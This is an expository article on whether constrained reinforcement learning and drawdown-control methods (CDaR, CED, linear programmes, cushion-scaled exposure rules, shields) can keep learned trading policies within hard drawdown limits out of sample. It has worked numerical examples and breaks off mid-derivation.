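# Hard drawdown limits for learned trading policies: can constrained reinforcement learning keep them out of sample?

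## Drawdown limits and the meaning of a hard limit

Drawdown is the fall of an investment account from its highest past value, as a share of that value. An account that climbs to 10 million dollars and then slips to 9 million has a drawdown of 10 per cent. A drawdown limit caps this fall. Fund managers and bank traders have long worked under such limits. It is harder to say whether a trading policy that a machine has learned from past prices can stay within a limit on later prices, and the answer depends largely on what "limit" means.

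Limiting drawdowns is useful partly because large losses are hard to recover. After a drawdown of *d*, an account needs a gain of *d*/(1 − *d*) to return to its old high, which is 25 per cent after a fall of 20 per cent and 100 per cent after a fall of 50 per cent. Clients and employers tend to lose patience well before losses get that large. Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2003) wrote in *Portfolio Optimization with Drawdown Constraints* that a client decides whether to fire a manager mostly on the size and length of the account's drawdown. They reported that a bank reviews a trader who manages its own money at a drawdown of around 15 per cent of the backing equity, and may shut the trader down at around 20 per cent. These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and they vary between firms. Drawdowns are more dangerous for investors who borrow. In *Drawdown*, Goldberg and Mahmoud (2016) describe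 an investor who trades on credit, cannot find funding after an abrupt fall, and has to sell near the bottom, missing any later recovery.

### Maximum drawdown and CDaR

Let *V*(*k*) be the account value after period *k*. Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, defines the running maximum, the drawdown and the maximum drawdown over *N* periods as

$$V_{\max}(k)=\max_{0\le i\le k}V(i),\qquad d(k)=\frac{V_{\max}(k)-V(k)}{V_{\max}(k)},\qquad d^{*}=\max_{0\le k\le N}d(k).$$

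The maximum drawdown keeps only the single worst moment. At the other extreme, the average drawdown gives every moment equal weight. Chekhlov and colleagues introduced Conditional Drawdown-at-Risk (CDaR) to cover the ground in between. One picks a confidence level α, sorts the *n* observed drawdowns from largest to smallest, and averages the worst (1 − α) share of them:

$$\mathrm{CDaR}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}d_{(j)},\qquad m=(1-\alpha)\,n,\qquad d_{(1)}\ge d_{(2)}\ge\dots$$

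With α = 0 this is the average drawdown, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the maximum. When *m* is not a whole number, a longer formula gives the borderline drawdown a partial weight. The same formula also lets a linear programme handle the constraint. Chekhlov and colleagues measured falls in uncompounded profit relative to the starting capital. The percentage form above applies their averaging to Hsieh's definition of drawdown.

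Ten account values are enough to see the three measures come apart.

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account value | 100 | 110 | 99 | 104.5 | 121 | 96.8 | 108.9 | 121 | 114.95 | 121 |
| Running maximum | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 121 | 121 | 121 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| Drawdown (%) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The maximum drawdown is 20 per cent and the mean is 5 per cent. The worst fifth consists of two observations, 20 and 10, so CDaR at α = 0.8 is 15 per cent. A manager with a CDaR limit of 15 per cent has therefore kept within it, although the account fell by 20 per cent. A single drawdown of 30 per cent among nine zeros would give the same CDaR. Over a year of 250 daily values, the worst fifth has 50 members, so the worst day has a weight of only one fiftieth in the average.

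Chekhlov and colleagues preferred averaging the worst drawdowns to using the maximum, for a statistical reason. The maximum depends on one observation, so a portfolio tuned to it may mostly reflect that one event. In their futures portfolios, an average over the worst 5 per cent of drawdowns gave more stable weights. This is a good argument about estimation, but it is of little use to a trader whose employer closes the account at a 20 per cent drawdown, because a single drawdown of that size is enough to close it.

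Maximum drawdown also depends on how often someone values the account. If we take only every second observation of the same account, starting with the first, the values are 100, 99, 121, 108.9 and 114.95, and the maximum drawdown falls to 10 per cent. Goldberg and Mahmoud give the flash crash as a real example, because daily data omit a plunge that reverses within the day. A limit on closing values is therefore different from a limit on values at every moment.

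### Dependence on the path

Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. At the fourth observation the account stands at 104.5 and its running maximum is 110, so the lowest value the limit allows, the floor, is 88 and the cushion above it is 16.5. If the account had instead reached 121 before returning to 104.5, the floor would be 96.8 and the cushion 7.7, less than half as large at the same balance.

Maximum drawdown also depends on the order of returns. Two gains of 25 per cent and two losses of 20 per cent bring an account of 100 back to 100 in any order. If gains and losses alternate, starting with a gain, the account runs 125, 100, 125, 100 and the maximum drawdown is 20 per cent. If both losses come first, it runs 80, 64, 80, 100 and the maximum drawdown is 36 per cent. Goldberg and Mahmoud found some evidence of this effect in data on US shares and bonds, where the tendency of one return to resemble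 the last correlated much more strongly with their measure of extreme drawdowns than with volatility or a standard measure of tail losses.

So nobody can read the distance to the limit off the current balance. Hsieh tracks the account value and the running maximum together, and calls a state safe when

$$(1-d_{\max})\,V_{\max}(k)\le V(k)\le V_{\max}(k),$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the drawdown limit. The two numbers suffice: given both, the rest of the account's past has no further bearing on whether the next return causes a breach, meaning a drawdown above the limit. A trading system that reads prices and its current balance, but has no record of its own high, lacks an input that it needs.

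### Policies, constraints and shields

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, which in this case are trades. In recent work it is usually a neural network that takes in prices, indicators and current holdings. Reinforcement learning finds such a rule by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which an agent acts, its environment returns a reward and a new observation, and over many rounds the agent adjusts its policy to raise the expected reward. For a trading agent, the environment is typically a replay of past prices and the reward is some measure of profit. This loop has no drawdown limit unless someone adds one. One can subtract a penalty from the reward for unsafe actions, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them, even once it is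 fully trained.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the limit separate from the reward. In any Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, so the state has to include the running maximum. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the constrained version as adding a safety constraint that the policy must satisfy while it maximises expected reward. In the most common form, each step has a cost, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget.

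A shield leaves the policy unchanged but checks each action before execution and replaces any that it classifies as unsafe. A variant gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. The check has to look ahead, because an account can be within its limit today but hold a position from which no later trade could prevent a breach. Looking ahead requires a model of what the environment might do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents the need for an existing, approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when, as the method's main downside. Könighofer and colleagues also stress that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its model. In a market, that model amounts to an assumption about how far prices can move before the next chance to trade.

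### Four readings of a drawdown limit

Suppose a hypothetical policy has a maximum drawdown of 12 per cent in nineteen years out of twenty and 60 per cent in the remaining year. Whether it keeps a 15 per cent limit depends on which of four conditions the limit imposes.

| Reading | Condition on the year's maximum drawdown *d\** | Invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | *d\** ≤ 15% on every path that can occur | Fails: 60% can occur |
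| Probability limit | *d\** > 15% with probability at most 5% | Holds: the probability is 5% |
| Tail-average limit | The worst tenth of years average at most 15% | Fails: they average 36% |
| Expected-cost limit | The expected value of *d\** is at most 15% | Holds: it is 14.4% |

Only the hard limit rules out the 60 per cent year by definition, but it covers only returns that "can occur". Hsieh assumes a known set of possible returns for each period, called the return support, and requires the account to stay in the safe region for every return in that set. This guarantees the limit with probability one, without any estimate of how likely each return is, but only if actual returns stay inside the set.

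A probability limit needs a stated horizon. A 1 per cent chance of a breach each day becomes a 92 per cent chance of at least one breach over 250 independent days. Wachi and colleagues therefore constrain the probability of any breach over the whole episode. This still doesn't limit the size of a breach, and the invented policy would still pass if its drawdown in a bad year were 90 per cent.

Tail averages do take the size of losses into account. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the general form, a constraint on Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) that keeps the expected loss in the worst share of cases below a threshold. Applying this to drawdowns requires choosing which cases to consider. The original CDaR uses every date on one path, and IAQF's *Drawdown Part 1* extends it to all dates on many simulated paths. Goldberg and Mahmoud instead take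 the maximum drawdown from each path and average the worst of those, as the table does. Under either choice, milder cases in the tail can offset a drawdown far beyond the bound.

Of the four limits, the expected-cost limit protects least against a single bad path. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows why with a toy problem. An agent can go left, which adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed five, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly five units of damage. If the limit of five applies only to expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. The average reward is the same, but about a third of episodes end with more than five units of damage, and more than one in eight end with more than ten.

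A tight enough limit on the expected number of breaches also limits the probability of any breach. That probability can never exceed the expected number, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues discuss, so a budget of 0.05 breaches a year enforces a 5 per cent probability limit. But a 5 per cent probability limit does not enforce that budget. An account that spends sixty days beyond its limit in one year out of twenty has a 5 per cent yearly probability of a breach, yet it averages three breach days a year, sixty times the budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point for robots, that a suitable cost function can imply the probability constraint without being equivalent to it. A budget of exactly zero breaches would amount to a hard limit, except for events of probability zero, but no finite sample of paths can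 establish on its own that the expected number of breaches is exactly zero.

### One market history

All of these conditions refer to paths that could happen, but we observe only the one that did. The usual remedy is to split that path into in-sample and out-of-sample data. Data are in sample if someone used them to fit, tune or select the policy, and out of sample otherwise. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) lists problems with this split in finance. The signal is weak relative to the noise, the held-out period may be too short to support a conclusion, and researchers' knowledge of what markets did in that period may influence the design.

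Choosing the best of many strategies can produce a good past record by chance. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) gives an example using 800 days of a random walk, which has no pattern to find. The combination of four strategy parameters that did best on the first 400 days had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 1.62 on those days and −1.02 on the last 400. Choosing the policy with the smallest past drawdown from a long list of candidates carries the same risk.

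Walk-forward testing repeatedly fits a strategy on past data and tests it on the period that follows. This preserves the order of events but still evaluates only one historical path, as the textbook chapter *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* notes. In *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout*, Bendatu and Lu (2026) add invented next-day scenarios to training because historical data don't show what would have happened otherwise. Their method cut maximum drawdown by up to 53 per cent compared with other rebalancing methods, but a portfolio can achieve that relative improvement and still breach a fixed limit.

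Even a clean split does not help if the market itself changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the process that generated the training data and the one that the policy meets in use. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, treats it as a change in the mix of calm and crisis periods. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share *q* of the future, a model's expected error changes by

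$$R_{\text{future}}-R_{\text{train}}=(q-\pi)\,(R_{\text{crisis}}-R_{\text{calm}}).$$

If the error rate is 10 per cent in calm markets and 40 per cent in crises, raising the crisis share from 5 to 20 per cent adds 4.5 percentage points to the average error. Using 25 years of share indices, Poudel computed this penalty from the crisis share that actually followed the training period, and it tracked the real deterioration well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. An estimate from the training data alone showed no significant correlation. The formula covers only average prediction error, but drawdown also depends on whether the bad days come together, so it can worsen even when the average error does not.

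In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) trained agents on 2023 and 2024 data to trade 21 US stocks, then ran them on data from the first half of 2025, when a tariff shock shook markets. Over five training runs, the average maximum drawdown was 34.9 per cent for agents that used only prices and technical indicators, and 42.1 per cent for agents that also used features drawn from the news. Both averages were far above 20 per cent, the drawdown at which a bank might have closed the account under Chekhlov and colleagues' rule of thumb. Yang set no drawdown limit, so the result doesn't show whether constrained training would have kept the agents within one. The half-year also wasn't strictly out of sample, because Yang used it to judge how long to train.

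## Conditional drawdown in a linear programme

In the early 2000s, Chekhlov and colleagues formulated the choice of portfolio weights under a drawdown limit as a linear programme. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them, and standard software solves very large ones quickly. Their method takes one path of returns, usually the historical one, and produces a single set of weights to hold throughout. It assumes nothing about the probability distribution of returns.

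The programme can limit the maximum drawdown, the average drawdown or CDaR. Chekhlov and colleagues favoured CDaR calculated from the worst 5 or 10 per cent of observations. The maximum depends on a single event, and according to a textbook section, *10.5 drawdown portfolios*, tiny changes in the weights or the dates covered can alter it completely. In the average, many small dips that no client would mind dilute the serious ones. CDaR also rises when a deep drawdown lasts longer. Duration matters to futures managers because, Chekhlov and colleagues wrote, they very rarely keep a client whose account has been in drawdown for more than two years, even a shallow one.

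### The programme in full

Let $r_i(j)$ be the return of instrument *i* in period *j*, and $x_i$ its weight. Chekhlov and colleagues add returns up instead of compounding them, so the portfolio's cumulative return after period *k* is

$$w_k(x)=\sum_i x_i\,y_i(k),\qquad y_i(k)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_i(j).$$

The sums $y_i(k)$ are data, so $w_k$ is linear in the weights. Compounding would make it nonlinear, because it multiplies together returns from different periods, each of which depends on the weights. The drawdown is the highest cumulative return so far, including the starting value of zero, minus the current cumulative return, and is measured as a share of the starting capital.

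Taking a maximum is not a linear operation, so the programme needs auxiliary variables: a running peak $u_k$ and an excess $z_k$ for each period, and one threshold ζ. For *N* periods covering *T* years and a CDaR limit of ν, the programme is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,u,z,\zeta}\quad & \tfrac{1}{T}\,w_N(x)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \zeta+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}z_k\le\nu,\\
& z_k\ge u_k-w_k(x)-\zeta,\quad z_k\ge 0,\\
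& u_k\ge w_k(x),\quad u_k\ge u_{k-1},\quad u_0=0,\\
& x_{\min}\le x_i\le x_{\max}.
\end{aligned}$$

The conditions on $u_k$ make it at least as high as every cumulative return so far, so $u_k-w_k$ is at least the drawdown. The variable $z_k$ is at least the amount by which that drawdown exceeds ζ. If exactly the worst (1 − α) share of drawdowns lies above ζ, the left side of the first constraint equals their average, which is CDaR. Any other threshold gives the same value or a higher one. The left side is therefore never below CDaR, so any weights that satisfy the constraints keep the true CDaR within ν.

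Adding returns suited Chekhlov and colleagues' accounts because their trading system always took risk on the original capital. For an account that reinvests, this method can miss a breach of the drawdown limit. If three losses of 20 per cent are separated by gains of 20 per cent, the cumulative sums run −20, 0, −20, 0, −20, so the drawdown never exceeds 20 per cent. But an account that starts at 100 and compounds the same returns ends at 73.7, a drawdown of 26.3 per cent. Peng and Kim (2020), in *Portfolio Optimization on Multivariate Regime Switching GARCH Model with Normal Tempered Stable*, also add returns, arguing that this approximates percentage drawdown when returns are small.

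### Two instruments over five periods

Suppose a manager splits an account between instruments A and B, with weights that add up to 1. The manager limits CDaR at α = 0.6, the average of the worst two of five drawdowns, to 2.5 per cent.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of A (%) | 10 | −8 | 6 | −4 | 8 |
| Return of B (%) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cumulative return, half in each (%) | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
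| Running peak *u* | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Drawdown | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Excess *z* over ζ = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a share *x* in A, the account earns 6 + 6*x* per cent over the five periods, so the best portfolio holds as much A as the limit permits. Once *x* exceeds one third, CDaR is 9*x* − 2 per cent, and it reaches the limit of 2.5 per cent at *x* = 0.5. In the first constraint, ζ is then 2 and the excesses sum to 1, which gives 2 + 1/(0.4 × 5) = 2.5. The maximum drawdown at that share is 3 per cent. A manager who limited the maximum drawdown to 2.5 per cent would have to cut A to 45 per cent and would earn 8.7 per cent instead of 9.

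### Futures portfolios, 1988 to 1999

Chekhlov and colleagues ran the programme on the results of a technical trading system in 32 futures markets (currencies, government bonds, share indices and metals) from January 1988 to September 1999. The account had 20 million dollars of backing equity. Each weight had to lie between 0.2 and 0.8, which put total leverage between 6.4 and 25.6. The highest average annual return for each limit, as a percentage of starting capital, was as follows.

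| Limit | Return if it applies to maximum drawdown (%) | Return if it applies to CDaR, worst 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25.0 | 36.6 |
| 6% | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| 8% | 57.3 | 68.4 |
| 10% | 67.7 | 78.6 |
| 12% | 75.2 | 83.0 |

The CDaR column is higher because the same percentage is a looser limit on a tail average, which can never exceed the maximum. In the last row, the CDaR portfolio has every weight at its ceiling of 0.8. The results for maximum drawdown show that a manager who held this portfolio under a 12 per cent CDaR limit would have accepted a drawdown of more than 16 per cent in the same history used to choose the weights.

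All of these returns are in sample. Chekhlov and colleagues said they had not investigated whether fixed weights had predictive power. They expected CDaR to predict future risk better than maximum drawdown does, but left a detailed study to a separate publication. In their experience, looser bounds on the weights gave better past results but less stable portfolios in walk-forward tests.

### Results on later data

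Krokhmal, Uryasev and Zrazhevsky applied these methods to hedge funds in *Comparative Analysis of Linear Portfolio Rebalancing Strategies* (2002). According to Goldberg and Mahmoud, the paper compared drawdown constraints numerically with constraints on shortfall, the tail average of ordinary losses. Peng and Kim cite its case study, in which the optimal portfolio held only a few of hundreds of available assets when the weights were not capped. An optimiser choosing from hundreds of funds can easily pick ones whose past drawdowns were small, or offset each other, by luck.

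Peng and Kim ran their own test from January 2017 to September 2020, a period that includes the Covid crash. They used 29 shares from the Dow Jones index and three exchange-traded funds, with each weight between 1 and 15 per cent. Every two weeks they fitted a model of calm and volatile market regimes to the previous 1,764 trading days, simulated 1,000 paths of ten days, and chose the portfolio with the best ratio of expected return to risk on those paths. The ratio of mean return to realised average drawdown was 0.073 when they measured risk by CDaR at α = 0.7 and 0.064 when they used standard deviation, compared with 0.032 for equal weights and 0.011 for the index. The ranking was the same when they used realised maximum drawdown instead of the average.

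This is decent evidence that the whole procedure helped, but much weaker evidence about drawdown limits, because Peng and Kim set no fixed limit and a ratio can improve when returns rise. The choice of α barely mattered, which they suggest may be because ten-day paths leave little room for drawdowns to differ. The simulated optimum was also a poor guide to the realised one. With average drawdown as the risk measure, raising the required return above that of the simulated optimum increased the realised ratio from 0.072 to as much as 0.087.

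Another problem with short simulated paths is that each one starts with a fresh peak, so the optimiser treats an account already 15 per cent below its high the same as one at a new high. Setting $u_0$ to the height of the old peak above the current value would fix this and keep the programme linear.

It is unclear whether simulated paths work better than historical ones. Peng and Kim concluded that their model mattered more than the choice of risk measure, but their benchmarks were the index and equal weights, neither of which involves optimisation. *Dynamic Scenario-Based Portfolio Optimization for Multi-Asset ETFs* (2026) compared the two more directly by running the same optimiser on observed and simulated returns, though it used tail losses rather than drawdowns. The two inputs gave different estimates of the trade-off between return and risk, but the values of the resulting portfolios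 often moved similarly afterwards.

In *Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions*, Alzahrani (2025) trained a generative model on ten exchange-traded funds and penalised the average of the worst 5 per cent of simulated losses over one period. From 2020 to 2025, the maximum drawdown was 9.3 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent without the tail penalty and 21.2 per cent for equal weights. The method would have kept within a 10 per cent drawdown limit in those years, but the optimisation did not impose one.

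### How far the guarantee reaches

A solution to the linear programme guarantees that CDaR stays within the limit only on the path or paths that the manager supplied. The guarantee does not even cover the same returns in a different order. Swapping periods 3 and 4 of the small example gives the half-and-half portfolio cumulative returns of 6, 3, 2, 4 and 9 per cent. Its two worst drawdowns are then 4 and 3 per cent, so its CDaR is 3.5 per cent, above the limit of 2.5 per cent.

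Statements about new paths need an assumption about where paths come from. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) sets out a theorem for portfolios that satisfy a loss limit in every one of *S* scenarios, where the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution. With confidence 1 − δ, a new draw from that distribution breaks the limit with probability at most ε, provided that

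$$S\ge\frac{e}{e-1}\cdot\frac{D-1+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here *D* measures how many choices the optimiser has, and equals 9 for ten assets without short selling. The same reasoning applies to maximum drawdown if each scenario is a whole path, because a limit on each path's maximum drawdown is convex in the weights. By the formula, 99 per cent confidence that a year's breach probability is at most 5 per cent requires 399 independent years. A simulator can produce them in moments, but the theorem then applies only to further years from that simulator.

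A long history contains fewer separate drawdowns than its number of dates suggests. Neighbouring dates in one decline share a peak and most of their losses, so the several tens of observations in the worst 5 per cent that reassured Chekhlov and colleagues may cover only a few separate declines. In the small example, the drawdowns of 3 and 2 are both measured from the same peak of 6. Stony Brook University's *Case study background and problem formulations* applies the method to paths of roughly 1,175 dates, where the worst 5 per cent is about 59 dates. A single slump that stays deeper than every other for 59 dates would fill that tail. CDaR would then contain more information about the slump than the maximum drawdown does, but it would still depend on one event.

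### Averaging maximum drawdowns across paths

The tail average that Goldberg and Mahmoud use, conditional expected drawdown (CED), avoids counting one decline many times, because each path contributes only its maximum drawdown μ. When μ has a continuous distribution,

$$\mathrm{CED}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\mu\mid\mu>\mathrm{DT}_\alpha\right],$$

where the threshold $\mathrm{DT}_\alpha$ is the level that μ exceeds with probability 1 − α.

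CED and CDaR can differ widely when crashes are brief. Suppose 100 simulated paths have 100 dates each. Five paths have a 40 per cent drawdown on one date, and no other drawdown exceeds 5 per cent. CDaR over the worst 5 per cent of all dates averages 500 values, only five of which are 40 per cent, so it is at most 5.35 per cent. CED over the worst 5 per cent of paths is 40 per cent. CED is therefore the more useful warning under a 20 per cent shutdown rule.

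Goldberg and Mahmoud prove that CED is convex, so the CED of a mix of two portfolios is never higher than the weighted average of their separate CEDs. This makes it suitable for optimisation, though they left the empirical work to others. CED is hard to estimate because it depends on a small number of extreme drawdowns. They illustrate it with six-month maximum drawdowns of the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2013, a period with only 128 non-overlapping half-years, so the worst tenth has about 13 observations. Longer track records also shift the whole distribution towards larger drawdowns, so a CED limit means very little without a stated horizon.

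In an appendix, Alzahrani proposes a convex programme that applies this kind of average to simulated paths. It gives each path *s* a variable $M_s$ for its maximum drawdown and minimises the tail average of these variables, along with terms for return and variance. As printed, the programme has a flaw. It requires the peak variable to be at least its previous value plus the latest return, and the account's own cumulative return satisfies that condition. The "peak" can therefore fall along with the account, which makes every drawdown zero for any portfolio. Chekhlov and colleagues' conditions repair it:

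$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & \zeta+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}q_s+\text{return and variance terms}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & q_s\ge M_s-\zeta,\quad q_s\ge0,\quad M_s\ge u_{s,k}-w_{s,k}(x),\\
& u_{s,k}\ge w_{s,k}(x),\quad u_{s,k}\ge u_{s,k-1},\quad u_{s,0}=0.
\end{aligned}$$

Alzahrani did not test the proposal, and named drawdown control over several periods as future work.

The size of the programme may be an obstacle in practice. Vorobets, who promotes a rival measure, objects that CDaR on many simulated paths needs so many auxiliary variables that memory runs out. With two variables for every date, a peak and an excess, 2,500 paths of 21 days require 105,000. But Stony Brook University reports solving a CDaR case with 180 paths and 211,680 dates in total. These programmes also keep the weights fixed along each path, which more computing power would not change. The account therefore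 takes positions just as large when it is about to breach the limit as when it is at a new high.

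## An exposure rule that keeps the limit within assumed returns

An investor can reduce risky holdings as the account nears its drawdown limit. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns* (Grossman and Zhou, 1993) shows that, for an investor who trades continuously and has constant relative risk aversion, the optimal risky holding is proportional to the amount by which wealth exceeds the minimum the limit allows.

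The multiple of the cushion depends on the investor's goal. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives the formula for an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth. Without a limit, this investor keeps a constant share κ of the account in the risky asset, known as the Kelly share. With a limit, the same κ multiplies the cushion instead of the whole account:

$$u=\kappa\,\bigl[V-(1-d_{\max})V_{\max}\bigr].$$

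An investor with κ = 1.25 and no limit would borrow to hold 125 for every 100 of wealth. Under a 10 per cent limit, the same investor would hold 12.5 when the account is at its peak of 100.

The floor rises with every new high. Grossman and Zhou showed that when the account is at its peak, the floor is expected to grow faster than the account, so the investor can expect to hold less of the risky asset soon afterwards. Close to the floor, the investor can expect to hold more. Grossman and Zhou conjectured that such investors could create "resistance" in a market near its all-time high by being reluctant to add risk there.

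### Gaps between trades

While an account is below its old peak, the floor stays where it is, so every gain or loss on the holding goes straight into the cushion *C*. If the holding is κ times the cushion, an asset return of *x* changes the cushion to

$$C\,(1+\kappa x).$$

An investor who trades after every tiny price move keeps the bracket positive, so the cushion may shrink towards zero but never reaches it. If the price falls by more than 1/κ between trades, the bracket turns negative and the account drops below the floor. For a multiple of 4, that means a fall of more than 25 per cent.

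Finance researchers know this problem well from constant proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI), which applies the same rule to a floor fixed in advance. Balder, Brandl and Mahayni (2005) call it gap risk in *Effectiveness of CPPI Strategies under Discrete–Time Trading* and attribute it to price jumps and to limits on when investors can trade. Cont and Tankov (2009) point out in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in the Presence of Jumps in Asset Prices* that the risk grows with the multiple.

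Even rare price jumps can greatly increase the risk of finishing below a guaranteed amount. In *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators*, Paulot and Lacroze (2009) calculated this risk for a ten-year product with weekly trading, a multiple of 4 and an asset with 20 per cent volatility. Without jumps, the probability was zero to within numerical accuracy. When they added occasional jumps in both directions, with about one downward jump a decade averaging roughly 10 per cent, the probability rose to 5.7 per cent, with an average shortfall of 18.4 per cent when the guarantee failed. These are the adjusted probabilities that traders use to price options, not forecasts, but the difference between the two models is still informative.

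The rule can also lose its long-run growth advantage when trading happens at intervals, as Klass and Nowicki (2005) proved in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*. Hernández-Bustos and Hernández-Hernández (2022), in *Portfolio management under drawdown constraint in discrete-time financial markets*, characterised the best growth rate in that setting and proved that some strategy achieves it under suitable conditions. A trader who acts once a day therefore needs a separate argument for safety, based on how far prices can move in a day.

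### The condition for a safe trade

Hsieh and Barmish made that argument for markets without trading costs in *On Drawdown-Modulated Feedback Control in Stock Trading* (2017). In 2026 Hsieh extended it to include costs and any bounded set of possible returns, even if the set changes from period to period.

The state is again the account value *V* and the running maximum $V_{\max}$. In each period the trader chooses *u*, a list of the amounts of money in each risky asset, with negative amounts for short positions (bets on a fall). The market then produces a list of returns *x* from the return support $\mathcal{X}$. With cost rates ε, and no interest on cash, the account moves to

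$$V^{+}=V+u\cdot x-\varepsilon\cdot|u|.$$

Hsieh's theorem concerns an account that is within its limit now. The account will still be within its limit after every return in the support if and only if

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\,(-u\cdot x)+\varepsilon\cdot|u|\;\le\;C,\qquad C=V-(1-d_{\max})V_{\max}.$$

In words, the worst supported loss plus costs must not exceed the cushion.

The proof has two cases. If the new value $V^{+}$ is above the old peak, the drawdown is zero. Otherwise the peak has not moved, and the limit holds exactly when $V^{+}\ge(1-d_{\max})V_{\max}$. In both cases it is enough to compare the new value with the old floor. Substituting the formula for $V^{+}$ and taking the worst return gives the condition. An account starts at its peak, so it starts within its limit and stays there as long as every trade passes the test.

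The condition is also necessary, because any trade that fails it would breach the limit in the next period under at least one supported return.

Looking one period ahead is enough here because an account within its limit can always move safely to cash. This assumes that the trader can sell at the current price. The cost term in the model depends on the size of the position held, not on the amount bought or sold, so selling everything costs nothing. In a real market, paying for the sale would take an account exactly at its floor below it.

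The theorem holds even if daily returns depend on one another, as long as each return lies in the support. Bad days may cluster, and a trend may run against the account for months. If each day's return has a probability *p* of falling outside the support, the probability of a breach within *N* days is at most *Np*, by the same counting argument Hsieh uses for *p* = 0. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, that bound is about 2.5 per cent over 252 trading days.

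### A 10 per cent limit in numbers

Suppose the account may hold one risky asset, the limit is 10 per cent, the worst supported return is −12 per cent and there are no costs. The largest safe long position is the cushion divided by 0.12.

| Account value | Running maximum | Floor | Cushion | Largest exposure | Exposure as share of account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 83.3 | 83% |
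| 98 | 100 | 90 | 8 | 66.7 | 68% |
| 95 | 100 | 90 | 5 | 41.7 | 44% |
| 92 | 100 | 90 | 2 | 16.7 | 18% |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 110 | 110 | 99 | 11 | 91.7 | 83% |

A return of −12 per cent on the holding of 83.3 loses 10 and takes the account to its floor. A return of −20 per cent would lose 16.7, a drawdown of 16.7 per cent. The same return on the holding of 41.7 would take the account from 95 to 86.7, a drawdown of 13.3 per cent. An unexpectedly large fall causes the largest drawdown when the account is at a new high, because the rule permits the largest position then.

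The rule looks generous next to a fixed-weight policy, which returns the risky holding to the same share of the account every day. Such a policy does not react to losses, so a hard limit has to survive the worst supported return on every day of the period. Hsieh proves that over *N* days its worst daily loss, as a share of the account and including costs, can be at most

$$1-(1-d_{\max})^{1/N}.$$

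A 10 per cent limit over 252 days allows a loss of 0.042 per cent a day. If the risky asset's worst daily return is −12 per cent, the policy could hold only about 0.35 per cent of wealth in it, or about 4.2 per cent if the limit covers 21 days. A manager with fixed weights who holds more than this may well stay within the limit in practice, but cannot guarantee it on every supported path.

### Cushion and direction

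Doubling a position doubles both its worst loss and its cost. Hsieh uses this to split every safe trade into two factors:

$$u=C\,\gamma,\qquad \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\,(-\gamma\cdot x)+\varepsilon\cdot|\gamma|\le 1.$$

The cushion *C* depends only on the account. The normalised direction γ sets the mix of assets and how much of the cushion to put at risk, and its permitted values depend only on the support and the costs. In the single-asset example, γ for a long position can be anything from 0 to 8.33. Separating *C* from γ in this way requires that every position could lose money under some supported return. A position that could not lose money would offer a riskless profit, and its size would have no limit.

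A learned policy could supply the direction, with a neural network reading prices, news or anything else and producing a list of numbers *g*. The trading system would calculate the worst supported loss and costs for *g*, scale *g* down if their total exceeded 1, and multiply the result by the cushion. If the network produced *g* = 12 in the example, the worst loss would be 1.44, so the system would reduce *g* to 8.33. An untrained network would keep the limit as reliably as a trained one, because training affects only which safe trades the policy picks. Since every safe trade has this form, the scaling does not rule out any trade the theorem permits.

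Hsieh and Barmish had already noted that a trader can choose the multiple without regard to the cushion, and can vary it over time, as long as it stays in the permitted range. Hsieh does not train a network. The 2026 paper finds the best directions by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final period, for a trader who wants the highest expected final wealth. It assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next. Multiplying the account value and its peak by the same number multiplies every safe trade by that number too, so the calculation needs only the ratio $z=V/V_{\max}$. Starting from $J_N(z)=z$, the recursion is

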